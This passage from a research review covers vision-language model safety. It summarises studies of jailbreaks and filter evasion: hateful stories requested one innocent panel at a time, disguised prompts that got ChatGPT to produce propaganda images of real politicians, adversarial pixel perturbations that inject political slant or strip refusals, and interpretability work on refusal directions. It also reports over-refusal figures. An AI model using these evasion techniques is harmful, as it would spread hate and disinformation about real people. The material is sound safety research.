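Misreading the image explains only some of the errors. In 34% of the errors that Palaskar and colleagues analysed, the model had graded the photograph and the sentence correctly on their own but got the pair wrong. Telling models to analyse the picture, then the text, then both together helped weaker ones, and GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 46% to 54%. The instruction made almost no difference to stronger models, and the best score was 65%, compared with 91% for people.

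Palaskar and colleagues also compared VLSU with three older benchmarks, this time asking only whether each prompt was unsafe. The best F1 scores were between 95% and almost 100% on the older benchmarks and 75% on VLSU. VLSU is probably harder, as they conclude, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the older benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts. A model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on them but about 49% on VLSU, where a third of the pairs are unsafe. GLM-4.1V, a small open model, scored 99.8% on one of the older benchmarks and 52% on VLSU, so it may have been flagging nearly everything.

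### The borderline class

VLSU's borderline class covers image-text pairs that touch on a harmful subject without promoting harm, usually because the user wants to learn or discuss something. One example combines an image of Ku Klux Klan members with the question of why they wear white robes and hoods. A history student might well ask that, and a model should answer. The class mostly reflects the user's apparent purpose, so it isn't a midpoint on a severity scale like the one from bias to genocide.

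A model that grades a pair wrongly may still respond to it sensibly, so Palaskar and colleagues also measured refusals, though only for two models. Each model received the pairs once with an instruction that stressed being harmless and once with an instruction that stressed being helpful. The table gives the share of pairs each model refused.

| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
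|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With the cautious instruction, Gemini refused most of the borderline questions it should have answered. The helpful instruction fixed that, but Gemini then answered almost half of the unsafe questions. Neither setting would suit a newspaper that wants to caption pictures of extremist rallies without producing extremist propaganda.

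The trade-off looks different for Qwen. The helpful instruction made it refuse more safe and borderline pairs and fewer unsafe ones. An instruction can evidently make a model worse at telling safe pairs from unsafe ones, as well as change how readily it refuses. Both models are old, and two are too few to show how common either pattern is.

### Safe by accident

A model can stay safe just by giving irrelevant answers, as IDEFICS did. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, designed a test that distinguishes this from deliberate safety. They wrote 400 prompts, each pairing one of 200 photographs with a short sentence that is dangerous only in combination with it. A typical prompt pairs "Should I drink all of this?" with a photograph of a bottle of bleach. Half of the prompts ask for advice like this, and half state an intention.

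The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and labelled all 4,000 answers by hand. They called an answer safe by design if the model recognised the danger or refused, and safe by accident if it misread the prompt, asked what the user meant, or wrote something irrelevant. An answer counted as unsafe only if it encouraged or helped with the dangerous act. The last column below leaves out the answers that were safe by accident and gives the unsafe share of the rest.

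| Model | Unsafe | Safe by accident | Unsafe share of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM | 14.0% | 54.0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2-VL | 7.3% | 53.0% | 16% |
| MiniCPM-2.6 | 7.3% | 9.0% | 8% |
| Idefics-3 | 4.5% | 42.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |

Some of the open models appeared safe largely because they misinterpreted the input. Qwen-2-VL misinterpreted the picture or the text in 42.5% of its answers. xGen-MM often responded with requests for details that were plainly visible, as if it had received no picture. Qwen-2-VL and MiniCPM-2.6 have the same unsafe rate, but Qwen-2-VL's is twice as high when answers that were safe only through misinterpretation are excluded. This adjusted rate is only a rough guide to how a more capable version would behave, because misinterpreting a picture can also lead to an unsafe answer.

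To measure the effect of the pictures, Röttger and colleagues replaced each photograph with words naming what it showed. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of these text-only prompts, compared with 7.3% of the originals. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% for both, although it misunderstood more of the prompts with pictures.

The results apply only indirectly to hate speech because the prompts have no category for hate. They cover violence, other crimes, self-harm and a few other topics, such as conspiracy theories.

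Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They translated the prompts and had people grade 80 answers per model in each condition. Across the five models, about 11% of answers were unsafe whether or not the prompt included a picture, but the share of good, usable answers fell from about 67% with words alone to 48% with a picture.

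That average combines models that behaved differently. Pictures made Gemini somewhat less safe, while the open models mostly gave short replies that were harmless but useless. One of the open models, InternVL3, misread 22.5% of the pictures. Noe and colleagues also found that misreading a picture doesn't always make the answer safe.

### Words that models can't see

In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made over 4,500 posts that combine harmless text and pictures into a harmful message. The posts fall into five categories, one of which is hate speech. In a third of the posts, people and objects in an ordinary scene are arranged to form a word that a viewer can read by looking at the picture as a whole. The post becomes harmful only when this word completes a sentence printed at the edge of the picture.

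Four people who knew there was something to find read 96% of the words in these scenes, while the best of 12 models read 2.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 0.5%, though it read every word when the same text appeared in black on a white background. Its errors therefore came from failing to see the words, whereas many of the VLSU errors came from models that had understood both the image and the text.

Failing to recognize the word makes a model worse at moderating posts. It also gives some accidental protection when a user asks for more in the same spirit, because the model can't build on a word it hasn't read. That protection may not last, since training on these posts raised models' recognition by about 56 percentage points on average.

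### Hateful stories told one picture at a time

Meaning can also build up across several pictures. In a Nazi picture book from 1936, a prosperous couple consults a Jewish lawyer, and in a later picture the couple is poor and the lawyer is rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary, but together they form an antisemitic accusation.

Image generators can now keep the same characters throughout a conversation, which makes such sequences easy to produce. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these systems would block them. The researchers picked 55 posts that told a suitable story from 4,151 they had collected from the politics board of the forum 4chan. Fifty attacked a social group, most often Black people, and five were cruel versions of children's stories. The researchers rewrote each story as two to five descriptions of everyday scenes.

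The researchers requested the scenes one at a time, in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, from five models made by Google and OpenAI. They tried each version three times, for a total of 4,950 sessions. The models failed to produce at least one picture in only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions, and some of those failures may have been technical. People then judged whether each finished sequence conveyed a hateful message.

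Between 80.4% (Gemini 2.5 Image) and 99.0% (GPT Image 2) of the finished sequences were harmful. Counting the unfinished sessions as harmless lowers the range to 79–94%.

Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 produced hateful sequences in 97% and 99% of finished English sessions, but only 64% and 66% of Chinese ones. These two lowest rates are another case of accidental safety, because some stories depend on a sign or a speech bubble, and these models often drew meaningless shapes in place of Chinese characters. The newer models could write Chinese properly, so they lacked this protection.

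These models illustrated stories that the user had already worked out, so the experiment tests whether models comply, not whether they make a message more harmful. It also has no comparison in which the user openly asks for the whole hateful message at once, so it can't show how much the attacker gained by splitting the story up.

### Political images of real people

For political images, *PC²* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with plain requests. It uses 240 prompts about 36 public figures, most of them for scenes that could serve as propaganda. In 121 prompts, the politician appears with a charged object or gesture, such as an extremist flag. In the other 119, the picture includes a political statement, for example on a poster the politician is holding. A picture of a national leader is acceptable, and so is such a flag in a history lesson. The harm comes from combining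 them in an image that looks like a photograph.

In November 2025 the researchers entered the prompts in three versions of ChatGPT, which all used the same image generator. The filters blocked all 240 prompts when they were written in plain English. The researchers then disguised the prompts so that the filters were less likely to connect the politician with the object or statement. They counted an attempt as successful only if the system produced a picture in which the politician was recognisable and the political meaning was intact.

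| Version of ChatGPT | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 76% |

A cruder disguise succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time. Three older methods, built by other researchers for sexual and violent pictures, did worse, succeeding at most 8% of the time on the prompts about objects and gestures. These methods replace the forbidden element with something similar, which can work for gore, but a picture of an anonymous man with a flag does not work as propaganda against a particular president.

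OpenAI has since replaced the image generator, so the rates don't describe its current products. Other companies' filters were looser even on plain prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which Leng and colleagues call Gemini 3 Image, produced pictures for 77% of the plain prompts and 85% of the disguised ones.

Most of these pictures are neither hate speech nor political bias in the usual sense. One prompt describes a politician signing a page headed "Crimea is Ukraine", an opinion many politicians hold. The picture is harmful because the signing never happened, and the politician may not hold that opinion.

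### What the filters checked

ChatGPT's filters blocked every plain request to pair a politician with an extremist flag, so they could evidently detect that connection. The disguise worked by hiding the connection in the text. The hateful stories needed no disguise because the checks apparently examined each turn separately, and no single turn contained the message.

Leng and colleagues showed how much it helps to check prompts together. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite every prompt in a session so far, and it caught 107 of 110 hateful stories and wrongly flagged 2 of 110 harmless ones written to resemble them closely. The same model caught about two thirds of the hateful stories when it saw only the finished pictures. The prompts state what happens in each scene, so the model reading them had an easier task than someone who comes across the pictures online.

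Filters that inspect finished pictures did badly on both kinds of material. Choi and colleagues tested LlavaGuard, an open model that checks pictures against a written safety policy, on 207 of their political pictures. It flagged 33, often because it detected a hate symbol or another suspicious object. It described a politician giving a Nazi salute as a person in a suit waving a hand.

The 969 hateful stories in Leng and colleagues' test set contained fewer such visible clues. A version of LlavaGuard caught none of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%, OpenAI's moderation service caught 7.3%, and Q16, an older picture classifier, caught 34.9%. Some newer detectors target implied toxicity, but these general tools mostly look for objectionable content in a single picture, and showing them the panels together did not enable them to follow a plot. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's detection rate rose from 67%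 to 80% when it had to describe the story before judging it.

A clearer policy also helped with the political pictures. After Choi and colleagues added a rule about public figures in sensitive scenes, LlavaGuard caught 99 of the 207, with almost no false alarms. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the filter lacked information. It often didn't recognise heads of state, and it tended to pass writing in languages other than English as safe. It also had no way to check whether a politician really held the view on the poster. Hateful stories are difficult for a different reason, because detecting one requires knowledge of the stereotype that the last picture completes.

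Translating the disguised political prompts back into a single relevant language cut the success rate to between 14% and 18%. Adding the improved picture filter lowered it to 12% for GPT-4o. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, which covers an earlier version of the study, a strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt but in some tests also blocked every ordinary political request.

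## Pictures altered to steer a model toward slant or hate

Someone can adjust the pixels of the town-hall photograph so that it still looks like residents with placards but causes a model to write slanted captions or stop refusing hateful requests. Unlike the political pictures and hateful stories that got past the filters, such a perturbation contains no message that a person could read.

### How a perturbation can act as an instruction

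A typed instruction such as "answer with a Republican bias" affects a model through the vectors it adds to the input, and a picture adds vectors too. Engineers sometimes adapt a language model to a task by adjusting a few input vectors, called a soft prompt, until the answers improve, without changing the model's parameters. An attacker can't enter vectors directly into someone else's chatbot, but can adjust a picture until its vectors have much the same effect as an instruction.

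Pixels suit this purpose because, unlike words, they can change by very small amounts. Let $g_i$ be the amount by which the logarithm of a desired answer's probability rises when colour value *i* goes up by one step. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount $\delta_i$, the total effect is approximately

$$\Delta \log P(\text{answer}) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker raises the values for which *g* is positive and lowers the others. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, so even tiny effects add up. If each change added 0.00005 (an invented figure), the total would be about 7.5, and the answer would become roughly 1,900 times as likely. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the probability by only about 2%, because its effects mostly cancel out. A perturbation can therefore look like faint noise to a person and still strongly affect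 the model.

To calculate *g*, the attacker needs the model's parameters, so in practice the attacker has to use an open model. The picture works on a closed model only if it transfers, meaning that an input built for one model also works on another.

### Political slant in answers about ordinary photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used this method to slant models' answers about 15 photographs from two standard collections. ChatGPT wrote 100 questions about each photograph and answered them with the chosen slant. The researchers then adjusted each photograph to make such answers more likely. They used 40% of the questions for this and kept the rest for testing, so a model couldn't do well just by repeating an answer from the first set.

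The targets were three open models from 2023, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, each built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. The models answered questions about the original photograph, the original with an explicit written instruction to show the chosen bias, and the altered photograph without that instruction. ChatGPT classified each answer as left-wing, right-wing or unbiased. The table gives the share of answers with the chosen bias.

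| Model | Chosen slant | Original photograph | Open instruction | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Republican | 0% | 22% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Democratic | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| LLaVA | Republican | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| LLaVA | Democratic | 0% | 37% | 15% |
| InstructBLIP | Republican | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| InstructBLIP | Democratic | 0% | 10% | 37% |

The original photograph is a nearly ideal control because it differs from the altered one only in the perturbation, so the slant can't have come from the question or from anything visible in the picture. The effect was weakest on LLaVA, where the altered photographs produced the chosen slant about half as often as the open instruction did.

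On the other two models, the altered photographs worked better than the open instruction, but these early models were generally bad at following instructions. Even LLaVA wrote in Spanish only 1% of the time when the user asked for it, and 21% of the time with a photograph altered for that purpose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on picture descriptions suppressed some abilities of the underlying language model, and that the perturbation brings them back. Another, simpler explanation may be that the researchers tuned each photograph on 40 sample answers, while the open instruction was one short, untuned sentence. A longer instruction with examples might have narrowed the gap.

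The method also failed for some aims. Photographs meant to make answers negative in tone raised the rate of such answers only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP the rate fell from 26% to 18%.

The original photographs probably scored 0% partly because a model has little reason to mention party politics when asked about an everyday object. An unaltered photograph of a protest might produce some slanted answers. The judge also had only three labels to choose from, so 45% is the share of answers with any right-wing bias, however faint. ChatGPT wrote the sample answers and also graded the models, which may have made it more likely to detect the same kind of slant.

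### Whether the slanted answers made sense

ChatGPT also judged whether each answer fitted the question and the original photograph, since an irrelevant answer would reveal the attack. With the political perturbations, 93% of MiniGPT-4's answers passed, as did 96% of LLaVA's and all of InstructBLIP's. Averaged over the two parties, 42% of MiniGPT-4's answers were slanted. At least about 35% were therefore both slanted and relevant, even if all the irrelevant answers were slanted.

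Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared these photographs with ones altered by an older method, which makes a fixed set of harmful sentences more likely whatever the user asks. The photographs altered by the older method produced no relevant answers. The best-known results on hate speech, in which the attacker is also the user, come from this older method.

Relevance is a fairly weak standard, and the study didn't test whether readers would find the answers believable. A careful reader may also have been able to see the perturbations, because the limit on changes to each colour value was four times as high as for the pictures of landmarks in *Visual Memory Injection*. When the researchers halved the limit, photographs meant to draw positive answers from MiniGPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, down from 44%. They tested the lower limit only for tone, but it would probably reduce political slant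 too.

### Recommending a party that doesn't exist

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* tested newer models and had a narrower aim, to make them recommend the fictional National Freedom Party. The researchers altered 20 photographs of landmarks for each of three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They adjusted the pixels to make the model both answer correctly about the landmark in the first turn and recommend the party later. In a parallel test with a stock tip, when they dropped the goal of a correct first answer, the tip also appeared in answers about other things.

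The test conversations ran to as many as 27 turns, although the researchers had used no more than eight when they built the pictures. In some, the user asked unrelated questions, and in others, the user planned a holiday. An attempt counted as a success only if the model named the invented party, didn't mention its main American rivals, and hadn't brought the party up earlier. A keyword search checked these conditions. Four people read a sample of the successes and agreed with every verdict, but they saw no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the search had missed any successes.

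The political attack sometimes succeeded on all three models. In published conversations, each model recommends the party after 25 unrelated questions. The paper plots the success rates for this target only as curves, so they can't be compared precisely with MiniGPT-4's 45%. Across all four targets (a party, a stock, a car and a phone), Qwen3-VL generally resisted the attacks better than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

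An invented party makes a clean test because a model has no reason to name it without the perturbation. The test is less informative about real politics, because models have learned a lot about real parties and some may have been trained to stay neutral about them. An endorsement of a real party could therefore be harder to plant.

The models also made up reasons for their advice. In one conversation, Qwen3-VL said that the party wanted to cut unnecessary regulation, and in another it described the party as progressive. The perturbation apparently determined which party the model named, but not which positions it attributed to that party. The model openly promoted the party, but without the kind of consistent slant that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues wanted to produce.

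An attacker can try many pictures and post only those that work, so an average success rate understates what a determined attacker could do, although compressing or cleaning a picture may weaken the effect. But the user has to keep the picture in the conversation and ask how to vote, and it can be hard to get a subject to come up. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for or against a universal basic income. The researchers added prompts that encouraged people to discuss economic topics, but 40% of the participants in the treatment groups never had a conversation that mentioned the idea. The effect on opinions was small. The experiment used written instructions and a single issue, so it is only indirect evidence about altered pictures, but it is a reason not to assume that a steered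 answer changes a vote.

### Hate speech from a single picture

In the best-known experiment on hate speech, from 2023, Qi and colleagues built pictures that made their 66 derogatory sentences more probable, then paired each picture with 40 openly harmful instructions. Some were altered versions of a panda photograph, with a limit on how far each colour value could change. Another started as random noise and had no limit. They collected ten answers from MiniGPT-4 to each instruction and read them all. The table shows how often the model produced the harmful content.

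| Added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda, smallest change | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda, largest change | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Picture with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

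In the main result, identity attacks rose from 26.2% with an unaltered picture of a panda to 78.5% with an adversarial picture that started as noise. The two pictures look nothing alike, so part of the gap could be due to the strangeness of the second. Altered versions of the panda allow a stricter comparison. The smallest alteration raised the rate to 61.5%, and the largest brought it within a point of 78.5%, so the perturbation must account for most of the rise.

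Even with a harmless picture of a panda, MiniGPT-4 complied with a quarter of the requests for identity attacks and half of those for violent or criminal content, so the perturbation made an existing failure much more common. The sample was also small. Judging from the percentages, 13 of the 40 instructions asked for identity attacks and only three concerned hostility to humanity, so the result for hostility to humanity is far less certain than the one for identity attacks.

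The 66 sentences attacked a gender, a race and humanity in general, but the effect went well beyond them. Disinformation also became more common, and the identity attacks spread to groups including Jews, Muslims and disabled people.

In a second test, MiniGPT-4 continued 1,225 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and the effect was again strongest for the kind of text the researchers had used to build the pictures. Perspective marked 2.7% of the continuations as identity attacks with the unaltered panda picture and 17.4% with the picture altered without limit. Profanity rose from 25.1% to 43.3%, but sexual content rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. Perspective classifies identity attacks poorly, but the open classifier Detoxify showed a similar rise, from 1.5% to 10.2%.

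Adversarial text was weaker than the altered pictures. Qi and colleagues searched for a string of words that took up as many tokens as a picture and made the same 66 sentences more probable. The best string raised identity attacks to 58.5%, slightly less than the smallest change to the panda did, but it halved compliance with requests for violence and crime. They caution that better ways of searching for text might narrow the gap.

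### Why the slant and hate figures can't be compared

The success rates of 45% for Republican slant and 78.5% for identity attacks both come from MiniGPT-4, but they measure different tasks, so they do not show that hate is easier to produce. In the hate experiment, the user typed a request for hateful content, and the picture only had to stop the model from refusing. In the slant experiment, the user asked an ordinary question, and the picture had to make the model bring up politics that the user had not mentioned while still giving a relevant answer.

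Slant rose from 0% to 45% and identity attacks rose from 26.2% to 78.5%, so the increases, 45 and 52 percentage points, were much closer than the final rates. The slant experiment limited how much its photographs could change, but the picture that produced the 78.5% rate had no such limit. ChatGPT graded the slant by looking for any bias, and people graded the hate by looking for harmful compliance. Neither experiment scored how severe the responses were.

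A fair comparison would test one model with the same photographs and neutral questions. Researchers would alter each photograph once to elicit slant and once to elicit hate, with the same limit on pixel changes, and the same judges would grade the severity of all the answers. Hate speech might well be the harder target, because the model would have to degrade a group of people in reply to a polite question about a photograph.

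### Transfer between models

The pictures that Qi and colleagues built kept some of their effect on other models. One built for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations on InstructBLIP from 34.2% to 57.5%. On LLaVA, it raised the share from 9.2% to 17.9%, while a picture built for LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%. InstructBLIP may have been more vulnerable because it uses the same underlying language model as MiniGPT-4. The researchers reported the result for the strongest of four pictures for each pair of models, so a typical picture would probably have less effect than these figures suggest.

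Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer for tone but not for political slant. Photographs altered for one version of MiniGPT-4 also worked on several other open models. On InstructBLIP, for instance, the share of negative answers rose from 26% to 42%. The photographs had little of the intended effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those meant to make its answers positive lowered the share of positive ones from 28% to 23%, and those meant to make them negative raised the share of negative ones from 5% to 6%. The share of neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but that would be of little use to a propagandist. The researchers had picked the most successful of ten versions of each photograph, so a typical version would have done no better.

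The landmark photographs made for Qwen3-VL worked about as often on two models that other developers had adapted from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. That test covered the stock tip but not the political party. Products built on open models may therefore have the same weakness, but the paper describes attacking models available only through an online interface as an open challenge.

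*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a reason why pictures that defeat one model's refusals transfer poorly to other models. In earlier work that it cites, such pictures had little or no effect on other models in an open family, even when built against eight models at once. Adversarial text did transfer within the same family, mostly between models that shared an underlying language model. The paper argues that all these models have text in common as data, whereas a picture acts more like a direct change to one model's internal activity. A change that removes refusals in one model may not work in another whose internal activity is organised differently.

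The evidence is mixed. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17% to 35% for transferred pictures against three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Making commercial models see something else

Pictures that change what a model perceives transfer to other models much better than pictures that change how it behaves. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how differently designed models process basic visual features. Their attack alters a photograph so that a vision encoder represents it much like a chosen picture or phrase.

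In the test closest to politics, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". They then asked six commercial or open models, five times each, whether the photographs were authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image called the event fake every time, and Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time. The rates were 67.5% for both GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, 47.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because each model gave only 40 answers, and they would include any doubts a model had about the unaltered photographs. Still, for seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once.

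One of the eight photographs shows the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz. A model that calls it fabricated supports Holocaust denial without using hostile language. A toxicity classifier would probably miss the problem, and a judge who hadn't seen the picture might miss it too.

The same approach might produce a slanted caption. If an altered photograph made the model mistake the town-hall march for a riot, the model would call the marchers rioters just by describing what it detected. This is conjecture, but it would fit the attack's strengths, since the model wouldn't need to adopt a political view or break a rule.

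Open hate speech would be harder to obtain this way. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues explain that the attack can't achieve anything that a genuine picture of the chosen target couldn't. If a model refuses to degrade a religious group whatever photograph comes with the request, altering the photograph won't help. The attack could work if the refusal depends on the picture. Image generators that had refused to redraw explicit photographs did so 70% to 100% of the time after the photographs were altered to resemble toys to the models, and the results were still explicit. A hateful picture might get through in the same way, although these photographs were sexual rather than hateful.

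It is also easier to confuse a model than to make it give a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered portraits of ten public figures to make models mistake each person for each of the others. Four models failed to recognise the real person 84% to 96% of the time, but they named the attacker's choice only 22% to 54% of the time. Pictures with prominent writing were also harder to disguise, presumably because the models could still read the words. The placards at the town hall might therefore give that photograph some protection.

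*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports higher success rates than earlier work, up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models while building the pictures. An attack counted as a success if the model described the attacker's chosen scene instead of the real one.

Some newer models seem more resistant to these attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that the GPT-5 series resisted better than GPT-4.1 when asked whether an altered picture matched an altered text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that simple transfer works less well on commercial models because they differ more from the open models that attackers can study, though stronger methods recovered some of the lost effectiveness.

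Vulnerability also varies widely among small open models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attempts to plant a chosen description succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision when the attacker could make larger changes. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance. This counted only as a wrong description in the experiment, but in a war photograph it would change who appears to be attacking and who appears to be helping.

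## Why pictures weaken refusals

Even a harmless or blank picture can weaken a model's refusals, so an attacker doesn't always need to optimize an image's pixels. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 malicious questions paired with harmless pictures. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions as plain text, 5.5% when a caption replaced the picture, 56.9% with a blank picture, and 61.5% with the original picture.

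Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why pictures weaken refusals. Learning to handle pictures may weaken the effects of a model's earlier safety training. That training may have used mostly text and so carry over poorly to pictures. A picture may shift the model's internal state so that the model treats a dangerous request as safe. Or the model may detect the harm in a picture but fail to connect it with the request. More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

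### Safety lost during visual tuning

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues took Llama 2 Chat 7B, a text model trained to refuse harmful requests, and taught it to handle pictures. Although they removed unsafe text and images from the standard training data they used, the model's harmful response rate on text-only safety tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Its other language abilities hardly changed. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also reports that visual tuning damages guardrails from earlier training.

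Some of the caution that Llama 2 lost in the tuning was unnecessary. It refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous before the tuning, and 19.6% afterwards. The tuning also changed layers of the network that earlier research had linked to safety, but this doesn't prove that those changes caused the harmful answers.

This explanation predicts more harmful answers even without a picture. It explains why a vision-language model may be less safe than the text model it came from, but it can't account for the jump from 1.9% to 56.9% in LLaVA, because Liu and colleagues tested the same tuned model with and without a picture.

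### Safety learned mostly from text

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave a vision-language model, Tulu-2-VL, extra safety training on text alone. The rate of harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text tests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on tests with pictures. Training on examples with pictures instead lowered the rate to 14.0% on picture tests and 19.5% on text tests. Since this beat text-only training even on text tests, the picture examples may just have been better training data. Still, the first result shows that the benefit of text training can carry over only slightly to tests with pictures.

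Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the cause inside ten open models, including Gemma 4 31B. They searched for individual neurons that drive refusal. A neuron outputs a single number, and to test each candidate they replaced its output on harmful requests with its average output on safe ones, then checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. With harmful text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total. Disabling them all lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average.

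The same search with harmful pictures and a neutral request found at most nine neurons per model. Disabling them had no consistent effect on new pictures. But disabling the text neurons cut refusal by about 20 points even when only the picture was harmful. The models seem to handle some harmful pictures with the mechanisms they developed for text.

Other work also points to a safety mechanism partly shared between text and pictures. *SafeNexus* (2026) identifies neurons that support safety across several kinds of input, and *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports moderate overlap between the neurons for text and picture risks. A model whose safety training used mostly text may therefore still have a defence against pictures, but one that responds less reliably to them.

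Li and colleagues asked ten models to list the steps of an activity shown in a picture. All ten refused more often when the picture contained the harmful request in writing than when it showed a harmful scene. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89% of the time when the request was written and 58% of the time when it was shown as a scene. This fits the idea that refusal depends heavily on words, but a scene is also more ambiguous than a sentence, so a model may answer because it hasn't identified what the user wants.

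### A shift towards apparent safety

At each layer, a model computes a vector for every token. The vector for the last token before the answer is especially useful because it draws on the whole prompt. Researchers often average this vector over each of two kinds of prompt, such as those the model refuses and those it answers. They call the difference between the two averages a direction.

*Minionese* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal in text models. Removing it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect on whether it refused, so "the refusal direction" is still a useful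 simplification.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used such vectors to test whether pictures make unsafe requests look safe to a model. The researchers collected safe and unsafe requests with related pictures, then made a text version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. They left the request unchanged so that its wording couldn't explain the results.

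Next, they ran both versions through LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B and recorded the last-token vectors. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones using only these vectors. In the middle layers, it was right about 90% of the time for the text versions. A classifier trained and tested on the picture versions was right only about 65% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

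They then applied the text-trained classifier to the picture versions, and its accuracy fell to about 60%. It labelled about 70% of the unsafe prompts as safe, but still labelled about 95% of the safe prompts correctly. If a picture had only made the vectors noisier, the classifier should have made more mistakes on both kinds of prompt.

Finally, Zou and colleagues measured whether the shift caused by pictures pointed towards safety. In simplified notation, the two directions are

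$$s = \bar h_{\text{safe text}} - \bar h_{\text{unsafe text}}, \qquad m = \bar h_{\text{with picture}} - \bar h_{\text{with caption}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average last-token vector. The cosine between *m* and *s* shows how directly pictures move the vectors towards "safe". It was above 0.7 for the unsafe requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank pictures also moved the vectors towards "safe".

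To test whether the shift mattered, the researchers subtracted the part of it that pointed towards safety. For hate speech requests that came with a generated picture and writing, LLaVA's attack success rate dropped from 51.5% to 10.5%, close to the 8.7% for text alone. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the failure, though the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The captions are also an imperfect control, because a model wrote them with the request in view and may have made the danger plainer than the pictures did.

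This shift may be larger in some models than in others. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a wider gap between their picture and text vectors tend to answer harmful prompts less safely.

### Recognising harm but not refusing

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models mistake harmful requests for safe ones. They object that the evidence relies on prompts whose harm is mainly in the picture. Fraud, for instance, is hard to draw, so a model may fail to recognise it for reasons unrelated to safety training.

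The researchers paired openly harmful text with pictures, then compared the requests that models refused, the requests they answered, and harmless prompts. The last-token vectors formed three distinct groups, so the models represented the harmful requests they answered differently from harmless prompts. Many of the answers also included safety warnings. When the researchers shifted LLaVA's internal state from the "refused" group towards the "answered" group, it answered between 68% and 80% of the requests it had previously refused.

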